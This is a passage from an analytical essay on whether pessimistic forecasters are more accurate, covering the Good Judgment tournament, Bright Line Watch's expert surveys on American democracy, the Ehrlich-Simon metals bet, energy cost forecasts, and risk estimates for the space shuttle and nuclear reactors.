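|---|---|
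| Updating forecasts often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 |
| Score on a pattern-recognition test | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Describing oneself as a fox | 0.09 (not significant) |

The weak result for foxes does not overturn Tetlock's earlier finding. The volunteers placed themselves on the scale with a single question, and people may be poor judges of their own thinking style. Open-mindedness, measured with a seven-item questionnaire, did predict accuracy, but it accounted for only about 1% of the variation.

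Frequent updating was the best predictor of accuracy, partly because of how the project scored forecasts. It averaged each person's accuracy over all the days a question was open, so people who followed the news and revised their forecasts gained as the answer became clearer. When Mellers and colleagues scored only first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared. Updating is still a good habit, but it is less useful for judging the accuracy of someone who gives a single estimate of a risk decades away.

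Practice seems to have mattered too. The correlation between accuracy and the pattern-recognition test fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, as one would expect if practice partly made up for differences in ability.

Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the tournament. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) cites earlier research that ranks accuracy on past questions first among the predictors of individual success. Dispositional traits such as intelligence and personality come fourth, just ahead of tests of expertise.

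Mellers and colleagues list no measure of optimism in this study either. In *Predicting with Positivity*, a master's project that Mellers supervised, Antonio (2024) does list optimism among the qualities of superforecasters, the people with the best records in the tournament. But the description that follows is about self-belief and suitable confidence, which are different from expecting good outcomes. Antonio also notes that the survey of superforecasters was not designed to focus on personality traits.

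The project came closest to the question with a "fate score", which measured agreement with statements such as "Everything happens for a reason". Superforecasters scored lowest, and among all the forecasters, those who believed more in fate were less accurate. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner observe that people who find meaning in events tend to have greater well-being. They ask whether accuracy might bring misery, and answer that they don't know.

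Their caution is justified, because two correlations like these barely constrain a third. If finding meaning correlates at 0.3 with well-being and at −0.3 with accuracy, the correlation between well-being and accuracy could be anywhere from −1 to 0.82. Researchers would have to measure it directly, and well-being is not the same as optimism.

### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Tetlock had also asked 13 experts in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for much longer forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers and found that accuracy fell with time, and fell faster for changes of national borders than for the spread of nuclear weapons. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than the other forecasters, but specialists in border disputes were not.

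On average, the forecasters were too pessimistic about nuclear proliferation but not about border changes. They overestimated the chance that countries would become declared nuclear powers and underestimated the chance that borders would change, although the second error was clear only in the five-year forecasts. Proliferation specialists exaggerated less than the other forecasters, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers that made their field important. When the specialists gave a country a better than even chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

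The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher probabilities and have scored worse so far. The correlation between seeing deterrence as robust and lower error was about 0.5.

The more pessimistic experts scored worse on nuclear war, but that result rests on a single outcome. No nuclear war had happened by 2022, so whoever gave the lowest probability was bound to score best. Proliferation specialists had put the 25-year risk at 11% on average, and the other experts had put it at 18%. The specialists' average Brier score for the war forecasts was 0.01, against 0.06 for the others (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, reversing the order.

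They recommend a different rule for catastrophes, the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. If a disaster occurs, forecasters who gave it a 1% and a 10% chance get similar Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.81, but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 2.3. The logarithmic score gives a much heavier penalty for dismissing a disaster that then happens, but it still can't be calculated until the outcome is known.

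The answer scale was also too coarse for rare events. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their judgments on borders and proliferation were zero. Someone who thought a risk was 1% and someone who thought it was 4% would both answer zero.

Experts who thought deterrence was fragile did not, on average, forecast a wider spread of nuclear weapons than other experts did (the correlation was 0.00). The study included only 34 people, so it could have missed a modest link. Still, these experts' pessimism seems to have come more from particular beliefs about deterrence than from a general tendency to expect the worst. If so, an expert's record on one of these dangers would be weak evidence about their judgment of the other.

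## Political scientists' forecasts of harm to American democracy

No nuclear war broke out in the years Tetlock's experts were forecasting, and few borders moved, so their long-range forecasts are weak evidence of whether experts exaggerate dangers in general. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, has surveyed political scientists since 2017 and has asked them since 2018 how likely various threats to democracy are. These surveys provide much more evidence and are an unusually direct test of whether pessimistic forecasts are accurate, though they concern politics rather than technology.

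The analysis of these forecasts grew out of an academic dispute. Little and a colleague had argued that democracy ratings were falling around the world partly because the experts giving them had become more pessimistic. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, looked for such a bias in 19 waves of Bright Line Watch's surveys and did not find it. Unlike democracy ratings, however, forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Bright Line Watch invited Little to analyse its data, and they published the results together in December 2024. In Dartmouth's *Bright Line Watch Stands Sentry on Democracy* (2025), John Carey, who co-directs the project, called the work "a good reality check for us". The organisers had relied on their experts for years, so they had little motive to exaggerate the experts' errors.

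Across four survey waves, Little examined 69 events that were plainly bad for democracy and whose outcomes were known. One was election disputes leading to violence that killed more than ten people. Each event had 254 forecasts on average. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but 22% of them happened, a pessimism bias of 23 percentage points. In the October 2024 wave, the average forecast was 44% and only 11% of the events happened.

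### Which experts overpredicted most

Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and the most accurate, with a Brier score just below 0.20, but even they overestimated the chance of bad events by almost 20 percentage points. Experts in international relations, political theory and the politics of other countries were somewhat more pessimistic and less accurate. Those from smaller subfields or outside political science were the most pessimistic, and their score was barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

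Each expert had also rated American democracy from 0 to 100, and Little divided the panel into quarters by this rating. The quarter who rated it lowest overpredicted bad events the most and scored only slightly better than 0.25. The other three quarters were less pessimistic and more accurate. Experts whose forecasts were within 10 points of unbiased rated American democracy 70 on average, compared with 65 for the whole panel.

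Like the views of Tetlock's doomsters, a low rating is an opinion and not a measure of dispositional pessimism.

The gloomiest experts may not have known any less about the individual events, either. A Brier score can be split into two parts:

Brier score = (average error)² + variance of the errors

The first part is the penalty for bias, which is 0.04 for a group whose forecasts are 20 points too high on average and 0.09 for a group 30 points too high. That 0.05 difference equals the gap between the typical expert's score of 0.20 and the score for always answering 50%. Specialists in American politics may have been more accurate because they knew more, or just because they were less alarmed, and we can't tell which from the group averages.

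Experts who had completed only one or two waves of the survey were the most pessimistic and least accurate, while those who had completed ten or more were less pessimistic and more accurate. The long-term participants may have learned from watching feared events fail to happen, or the most alarmed experts may have stopped answering sooner.

### How the correction works

The experts' probability estimates were nearly right for the events they thought very unlikely, but much too high for most of the others.

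| Probability an expert gave | Share of those events that happened |
|---|---|
| Under 10% (average 5%) | 3% |
| 40% to 50% | Under 25% |
| Over 90% | 61% |

Little used this pattern to correct the forecasts. He fitted a smooth curve to past data on how often events happened at each forecast probability, then replaced each forecast with the corresponding value on the curve. He fitted another curve to the panel's median forecast for each event. This curve lowers a median of 50% to 14% and a median of 70% to 41%, but hardly changes medians near 100%.

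| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Individual experts, uncorrected | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 |
| Panel median, uncorrected | 0.17 |
| Panel median, corrected | 0.10 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Always 22% | 0.17 |

The last row is the score for forecasting the base rate for every event (0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.17). Individual experts did worse than this on average, and the panel's median only matched it. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knew the base rate in advance, but it shows how much the bias worsened the scores. A bias of 23 points adds about 0.05 to a Brier score, which is most of the improvement individual experts got from the correction.

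The median cancels errors that differ from expert to expert, and the correction reduces the pessimism most of them share. Together they lowered the score to 0.10, well below the score from forecasting the base rate alone. The panel was therefore good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, but its bias had hidden this.

The individual events show the same pattern. Of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50%, only one happened, the indictment of President Biden's son Hunter by the end of 2023. Of the 16 with a median above 75%, 13 happened. If 22% of all 69 events happened, only about one of the 13 in between did. So events the panel gave a 60% chance were unlikely to happen, but a forecast of 80% or more was good reason to worry. Someone who dismissed the experts as alarmists would have ignored their warnings about nearly all the bad events that happened.

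Little fitted the curves to the same events he used to score them, so the corrected scores are probably better than the method would achieve on new events.

### Other explanations for the high forecasts

The experts may tend to overpredict change in general. Too few of the events were good or neutral to rule this out, and a later wave of the survey provides some evidence for it. In Bright Line Watch's *Threats to democracy and academic freedom after Trump’s second first 100 days* (2025), the experts gave every event a higher probability than forecasters did on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, and Polymarket, a betting market. For example, the experts gave a 60% chance that a judge, James Boasberg, would hold the Trump administration in contempt of court, while the forecasters gave it 17%. General pessimism about democracy does not easily explain that gap, because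 a court enforcing its orders against the government is not obviously bad for democracy.

Some experts may also have answered 50% to mean that they didn't know. Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025) notes that the panel put several events near 50%, which often signals a lack of information. When only 22% of the bad events on a list happen, such answers look pessimistic.

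One question in the April 2025 survey asked for a number instead of a percentage. Experts and Metaculus forecasters predicted how many journalists would face criminal charges related to their work before 2027. The experts' median was 29 and the forecasters' was 53, so the experts were more optimistic here. This is only one question, but it suggests the percentage scale may account for some of the panel's apparent pessimism.

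The outcomes were also linked, as Little acknowledges. Three events did not happen even though the panel thought them very likely, and two of these concerned Donald Trump's behaviour during the 2024 vote. The panel expected him to attack the late shift toward Democrats as officials counted postal ballots, and to encourage violence and intimidation. Trump won, and Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) points out that he therefore had no strong reason to challenge the results. If he had lost, several of the feared events might have happened together, and the October 2024 forecasts would have looked much less pessimistic.

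Little still thinks the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was large and consistent across the waves. But four waves in one country are a narrow basis for conclusions about experts in general, especially since many of the questions concerned one politician.

### Corrected forecasts since 2025

All 69 events had resolved before Trump's second term began in January 2025. Applying the correction to later forecasts assumes that the experts' forecasts still relate to events in the same way. That assumption could be wrong if the experts became less pessimistic or if the events they feared became more common.

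In February 2025, Bright Line Watch compared its experts with Metaculus forecasters, whom the site rewards with cash prizes for accuracy. Before correction, the experts gave a 51% chance that before 2026 Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use troops within the country. The forecasters gave a 20% chance. After correction, the two groups' forecasts were much closer, with a correlation of 0.66.

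After the correction, the experts' forecasts differed most from Metaculus's on two questions, and the experts were more hopeful on both. The first was whether the Senate would confirm Kash Patel as director of the FBI, which it did soon after the survey. The second was whether at least one chamber of Congress would pass new limits on voting in 2025. A similar question, about whether Congress would pass such limits in 2025 or 2026, later resolved as yes. The correction seems to have gone too far in both cases, although Metaculus forecasters had cash prizes at stake and may have followed the news more closely.

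Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) applied the correction to forecasts of ten events that could happen before 2027. The table compares the forecasts for seven of them with the outcomes given in Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). The raw figures marked "about" are estimated from how the correction changed other forecasts.

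| Event before 2027 | Raw median | Corrected | Had it happened by August 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court | 50% | 14% | No |
| Use of the Insurrection Act | 65% | 30% | No |
| Imprisonment of a US citizen abroad | 70% | 41% | No |
| Altering or delaying major economic data | 80% | 65% | No |
| An order to federal law enforcement not to enforce a court order | About 75% | 53% | No |
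| An attempt to revoke a naturalised American's citizenship over later conduct | About 75% | 53% | Yes |
| Justice Department leaders overriding normal procedures to pursue a critic of the president | About 70% | 41% | Yes |

If none of the other five events happens by the end of 2026, the correction will have improved the experts' Brier score on this list from about 0.36 to 0.22. That is a large improvement, but the new score is only a little better than always answering 50% would earn, and slightly worse than the 0.21 from always answering 22%. The correction made the forecasts more accurate for every event except the two that have happened. With so few events, one or two surprises would change the result considerably. An eighth event, Justice Department leaders overriding normal procedures to protect the president or his allies, has also happened.

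After correction, the experts' forecasts were no longer consistently more pessimistic than those of other forecasters. Metaculus gave higher probabilities than the experts for six of the ten events, including the two in the table that happened (60% and 67%). But its forecast for the imprisonment of a citizen abroad was lower, at 23%.

The correction may now be too strong. By August 2026, 11 of the 37 threats (30%) that Bright Line Watch and Metaculus were tracking for 2025 and 2026 had happened, with more than four months left, compared with 22% of the events behind the original correction. The two lists contain different questions, so this is only weak evidence that bad events have become more common. If they have, a correction based on earlier years will make the experts' forecasts too low.

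Bright Line Watch applied a correction again in July 2026, when it surveyed 568 experts about six possible events. The experts' corrected forecast was a 14% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede after the November elections. Metaculus put the chance at 17%, and forecasts from three AI systems ranged from 26% to 42%. Metaculus also gave a 45% chance that the president or another official would tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027 or 2028, while the experts' corrected forecast and the AI forecasts were all between 11% and 24%.

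The experts have also been too pessimistic so far about their own future opinions. In September 2025 they rated American democracy at 54 and expected to rate it at 47 in 2027. By July 2026 their average rating had risen to 60. Other forecasts of the experts' rating were also too low. Metaculus forecast 50 for the end of 2025, and an AI system called Mantic forecast 52, but Bright Line Watch found that the rating was 60 in late December. It fell to 56 after American forces captured Venezuela's president in early January.

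The July 2026 survey also asked experts what would happen if the feared events took place. If a losing candidate refused to concede, they gave a 27% chance that the winner would not be sworn in by the end of January 2027. Bright Line Watch thought this was probably too high but could not correct the figure, because it had no earlier forecasts of this kind to compare with outcomes. This problem would be worse for estimates of catastrophe from AI.

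## Forecasts of resource prices and clean-energy costs

The dispute between Tetlock's doomsters and boomsters also produced a famous bet in 1980, when the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon wagered on whether the prices of five metals would rise or fall over the next ten years. People still cite the result as proof that pessimists get the future wrong. Specialists' forecasts of energy costs are less famous but provide better evidence. Both cases concern gloomy forecasts, specifically those that doubted technology would overcome a shortage or become cheap, but nobody measured whether the forecasters were pessimistic by temperament.

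### The bet on five metals

Ehrlich became famous with *The Population Bomb* (1968), which argued that population was growing faster than the supply of food and other resources. He expected raw materials to become much more expensive as they ran short. Simon thought shortages led people to fix them. Human Progress' *Luck or insight* lists the four responses he expected when a price jumped: people would use less, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. He expected the price to end up lower than before the jump.

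Simon let Ehrlich choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away. With two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a ten-year term. They put $200 on each metal at its September 1980 price, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). Simon would pay the difference if the same amounts of metal cost more in total in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less.

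The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation, tin and tungsten by more than half. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

### Re-running the bet over other decades

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, calculated who would have won if Simon and Ehrlich had made their bet in each year from 1900 to 1998. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 bets, with an average profit of 12.8%. The 1980s were among his 15 worst ten-year periods, and 1998 to 2008 was his best. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the bet as an investment and considered what each man could have known in 1980. They also concluded that Ehrlich should have won more often than not, if he had chosen his metals and amounts carefully.

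Simon does better in other re-runs of the bet. Our World in Data scored each metal separately, while Human Progress measured the basket's price by how long a blue-collar worker would have to work to buy it.

| Re-run | Price measure | Length of bet | Share Ehrlich wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Basket, after inflation | 10 years | 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Basket, after inflation | 25 years | 59.5% |
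| Our World in Data | Each metal, after inflation | 10 years | About half |
| Human Progress | Basket, in hours of work | 10 years | 45.8% |
| Human Progress, without war years | Basket, in hours of work | 10 years | 30.1% |

Measuring prices in hours of work makes the bet easier for Simon to win. If wages double after inflation and the price of copper only keeps up with inflation, copper takes half as many hours of work to buy. Simon would then win even though the inflation-adjusted price, which the two men had agreed to use, had not fallen. Hours of work are a good measure of what people can afford, but the measure Kiel and colleagues used is closer to the terms of the bet.

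The 99 bets overlap heavily, however. The bets starting in 1950 and 1951, for example, share nine of their ten years. The whole period contains only ten separate decades, and a fair coin comes up heads at least six times in ten tosses about 38% of the time. So although the re-runs show that Simon's win owed a lot to timing, they don't show that Ehrlich's side was more likely to win.

They also don't support Ehrlich's theory, which implied that prices would rise a long way. Our World in Data finds that the five metals cost about as much as they did in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Ehrlich's average profit in the re-runs is compatible with flat long-run prices. If a price halves in one decade and doubles in the next, the buyer loses 50% and then gains 100%, an average gain of 25%, even though the price ends where it started.

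Lawn (2010) objects in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices show how scarce resources are relative to one another, not whether resources as a whole are running out. That may be so, but Ehrlich had predicted that prices would rise and accepted prices as the test.

### Why the bet says little about temperament

The five metals in the bet provided less evidence than five independent tests would have. Kiel and colleagues point out that business cycles, cartels, political upheaval and speculation all affect metal prices, and a recession can push down all five at once. If the price changes of any two of the metals had a correlation of 0.5, the five would provide only as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent metals. The bet also compared only one pessimist with one optimist, and neither gave a probability that anyone could score.

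Ehrlich blamed his loss on not knowing enough economics in 1980 to see how markets could drive down commodity prices, according to Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), which a friend wrote after Ehrlich died that March. An equally pessimistic economist might have turned the bet down. Simon also lost a bet on an optimistic forecast. In 1996 he bet $1,000 that timber would become cheaper over the next five years, and he conceded a year later because he expected prices to stay above their starting level.

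Ehrlich's forecasts about food are stronger evidence against him, because the result doesn't depend on the choice of decade. He predicted widespread food shortages and large famines. Our World in Data notes that these did not happen and that the food supply per person has grown since the 1980s. He also said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Taken literally, that is a 50% forecast with a Brier score of 0.25, while a 1% forecast would have scored 0.0001. But the food and metals forecasts came from a single theory about population and resource limits, so they are closer to one large mistake than to several separate ones.

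### Wind power became cheap faster than specialists expected

Energy planners can estimate what technologies will cost decades from now through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgments from specialists. In *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016) reported a 2015 survey of 163 wind specialists. The specialists estimated levelised cost, the price per unit of electricity that a wind farm must earn to cover its building, running and financing costs. They gave a middle estimate and a low one, which they thought costs had only a 10% chance of falling below.

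The wind specialists' middle estimates implied that costs would fall by 24% to 30% by 2030 and by 35% to 41% by 2050, according to Berkeley Lab, the US national laboratory that led the work. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, compared these forecasts with actual costs and found that by 2019 costs had already fallen by 28% to 36% on land and by 28% to 49% at sea. Costs had fallen at least as much in five years as the specialists had expected in about sixteen. Even the low estimates of most specialists were too high.

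Falling interest rates and steel prices helped lower costs, and the researchers had asked the specialists to ignore such changes. Adjusting for them narrows the gap for onshore wind by only about 5% of the cost. Auctions that made developers compete on price, and turbines that grew unexpectedly fast, were probably more important. The specialists had expected the typical European offshore turbine to grow from 3.4 megawatts in 2014 to 11 in 2030. By 2019 it had reached 7 megawatts, which was nearly half the expected growth in less than a third of the time.

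The specialists surveyed here were too pessimistic about their own technology, although people who run these surveys often worry that specialists will be too optimistic. The more optimistic ones made more accurate forecasts, but this is weak evidence that they were more skilled, because almost everyone's cost estimates were too high and lower ones were bound to score better.

The more accurate specialists also gave wider ranges. Admitting uncertainty should help a forecaster whether costs turn out higher or lower than expected, but Wiser and colleagues measured only the range between the middle and low estimates, and costs turned out lower than expected. Their data therefore can't show whether these specialists were suitably unsure or just more optimistic.

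When Wiser and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 specialists, the new group expected costs to fall by 37% to 49% by 2050. Their forecasts of 2050 costs were 54% lower than the 2015 group's for ordinary offshore wind farms and 43% lower for onshore ones. The new group started from lower current costs but expected percentage falls similar to those in the earlier survey. That could be sensible, since rapid progress may not last.

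### Experts compared with simple cost curves

Researchers can also forecast costs by extending past trends. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles:

Cost = starting cost × (total production / starting total)^(−b)

The percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production, called the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 20%, three doublings cut the cost to 0.8³, or about 51%, of its starting level. Under a general form of Moore's law, cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law made the best forecasts.

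Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared rules of this kind with specialists. They checked past forecasts for six energy technologies, made at most ten years ahead, against actual costs in 2019. The rules did better overall. Their ranges contained the true cost much more often, and, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, their middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The researchers caution that six technologies are too few to show that rules generally beat specialists, especially because their costs are correlated.

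The specialists and the formula were both too pessimistic, with middle forecasts above the true cost for five of the six technologies. Because a formula can't be pessimistic by temperament, its errors suggest that much of the specialists' pessimism had other causes. Meng and colleagues point to new policies and market forces, which made the recent past a poor guide. For onshore wind, the long-run learning rate had been 10% to 20%, but from 2014 to 2019 it was 35% to 46%, so extending the old trend would have produced an error as large as the specialists' error.

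Forecasts of battery prices were even further off. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes 1,100 expert forecasts. They varied widely, but a curve fitted through them reaches about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices fell to that level in 2024.

| Technology | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power | 24% to 30% cheaper in 2030 than in 2014 | 28% to 36% cheaper on land and 28% to 49% cheaper at sea by 2019 |
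| Battery packs | About $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050 | About $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2024 |
| Nuclear plants | Lower building costs than those that followed | Costs rose faster than three forecasting methods had indicated |

The nuclear figures come from *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021), which compared forecasts from a specialist survey, an engineering study and a learning curve with costs over the following years. All three were too optimistic. Forecasters in a later tournament on existential risk were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. Doubt about a new energy technology is therefore sometimes justified.

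How a technology is made seems to matter more than how optimistic its forecasters are. Gambhir and colleagues cite research finding that costs fall faster for small, simple, mass-produced products. Nuclear plants, by contrast, are huge projects that often lack a standard design. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method based on this pattern. Specialists rate how complex a technology is and how much each unit must be customised, and researchers use those ratings to estimate its learning rate. When the method was tested on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, its cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. Specialists may describe a technology more accurately than they predict its price.

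### Cheaper technology and forecasts of harm

Simon's mechanism depends on prices, because someone has to be able to profit from solving a shortage. Legal Planet argues that this leaves out clean air, a stable climate and other things nobody can buy or sell. Ehrlich came to agree, and in the 1990s he and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet. They listed 15 trends they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide levels in the air, tropical forest area and deaths from AIDS.

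Simon refused to bet on the 15 trends, saying this was like betting on the condition of a running track instead of the athletes' performances. He would have lost on 11 of them, so the two men would have swapped places as winner and loser because the questions had changed. Neither list measured harm very well. Most of the 15 trends were already under way, so predicting them took little insight, and some weren't clearly bad. Less farmland per person, for example, could mean that each field produces more food.

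A few months after Ehrlich lost his bet, another pessimist, the climate scientist James Hansen, won one. He collected $100 from Hugh Ellsaesser, who doubted his warnings about global warming, when 1990 set temperature records on all three measures they used. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows quotes Ellsaesser as saying he thought Hansen had "lucked out."

Ehrlich's famine forecasts did concern harm, but they failed for much the same reason as the forecasts for wind and batteries, because he underestimated how much people would produce. Underestimating technical progress makes a forecast of shortage too gloomy, but it can make a forecast of harm from the technology itself too hopeful, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. The record on energy costs is a reason to take fast-progress forecasts seriously for products that factories can make in large numbers. It is little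 help in predicting how often those products will fail or how many people they will hurt. For example, a forecaster could have predicted the rising cost of nuclear plants exactly and still been badly wrong about the chance of a meltdown.

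## Risk estimates for the space shuttle, nuclear reactors and the year 2000 bug

Occasionally a machine runs long enough for people to compare engineers' and officials' estimates of its chance of disastrous failure with its actual record, as happened with the space shuttle and nuclear reactors. Forecasts about the year 2000 computer bug are harder to judge because people acted on the warnings. Here a pessimist is someone who made a gloomy forecast, since nobody measured these forecasters' temperaments.

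### The space shuttle

The shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing the seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers at NASA put the risk of such a loss at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

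NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If every flight has the same independent chance p of disaster, the chance of at least two losses is

1 − (1 − p)^135 − 135p(1 − p)^134

That is about 39% if p is 1 in 100, and about one in a million if p is 1 in 100,000.

The Brier scores barely differ, at 0.0146 for the engineers and 0.0148 for the managers, because both groups were nearly right about the 133 safe flights and badly wrong about the other two. The logarithmic score, which Tetlock and colleagues recommend for catastrophes, shows a much larger difference, at 0.08 per flight for the engineers and 0.17 for the managers.

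Feynman collected the engineers' figure after the accident, so hindsight may have made it more pessimistic. Some other estimates were made earlier. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, lists several of those below.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Losses implied over 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers, before the accident | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
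| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983 | About 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| NASA engineers, reported after the accident | About 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Study for NASA, 1995 | 1 in 131 | 1.0 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 | 0.6 |
| Actual losses | | 2 |

The Wiggins company relied on engineering judgment, while Weatherwax made more use of failure data. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that NASA required its early analysts to treat NASA experts' opinions as data. Those experts put the chance of a booster rocket failing at 1 in 100,000, with no formal analysis to support that estimate.

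Even the engineers were probably too hopeful about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculated the risk using 30 years of flight experience and put it at about 1 in 12 for the first flight. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. The early figures may be somewhat too high, because they imply that NASA had only a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last one without losing a shuttle. But the engineers would be right about those flights only if the figures were about ten times too high.

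Engineers did not always give pessimistic estimates. When Feynman asked how likely the main engines were to cause a mission to fail, engineers at Rocketdyne, which made them, said 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The main engines caused neither of the two shuttle losses. If they had destroyed a shuttle on 1 flight in 50, the chance of no such loss in 135 flights would have been only 7%, compared with 64% at 1 in 300. The most pessimistic estimate therefore looks too high, but 135 flights are far too few to show whether 1 in 300 or 1 in 10,000 is more accurate.

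NASA officials treated earlier successful flights as evidence of safety. But even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, 24 safe flights in a row had a 79% chance of happening. That record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'.

The successful flights had also produced warnings. Hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster to a depth of one third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed, even if the bridge doesn't collapse.

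### Core melts in nuclear reactors

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In a core melt, the fuel overheats and melts, which can release large amounts of radioactivity. American reactors of the kind the study covered had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, so Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his team had to build their estimate from smaller failures.

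Analysts used event trees to trace what could follow an initial fault in a reactor, such as a burst pipe, depending on which safety systems worked. They then used fault trees to estimate how often each system would fail, from data on pumps, valves and human error. If a reactor's pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and its emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that sequence causes a meltdown once in 100,000 years.

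Multiplying the probabilities of two failures gives the chance of both only if the second probability allows for whatever caused the first failure. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, gives the example of Japan's Fukushima plant, where a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at once in 2011. If each generator had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that exactly 12 would fail together was about 1 in 100 billion.

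The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the study's use as proof that reactors were safe. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, Thomas Wellock's history for the NRC, a review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The review also criticised the executive summary for ignoring the uncertainty in the estimates, and the NRC disowned the summary. But *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends the findings of an electricity industry research institute, argued that the study's numbers were "most likely quite pessimistic" and, at worst, too low by a factor of less than four.

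Two months after the NRC disowned the summary, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Reactor cores also melted at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, had counted 20,551 reactor-years worldwide by January 2026. A risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implies about one core melt over that period, but counts of the actual number differ by source.

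Benjamin and colleagues count only the three famous accidents. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) adds a 1967 accident in a British power reactor. Raju omits that accident but includes two partial core melts at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. The original figures in all three sources end in 2011 or 2012. No power reactor is known to have had a core melt since then, so the table extends the figures to 2026.

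| Count | Core melts | One per how many reactor-years, to 2026 | Chance of at least this many if 1 in 20,000 was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 6,850 | 9% |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 5,140 | 2% |
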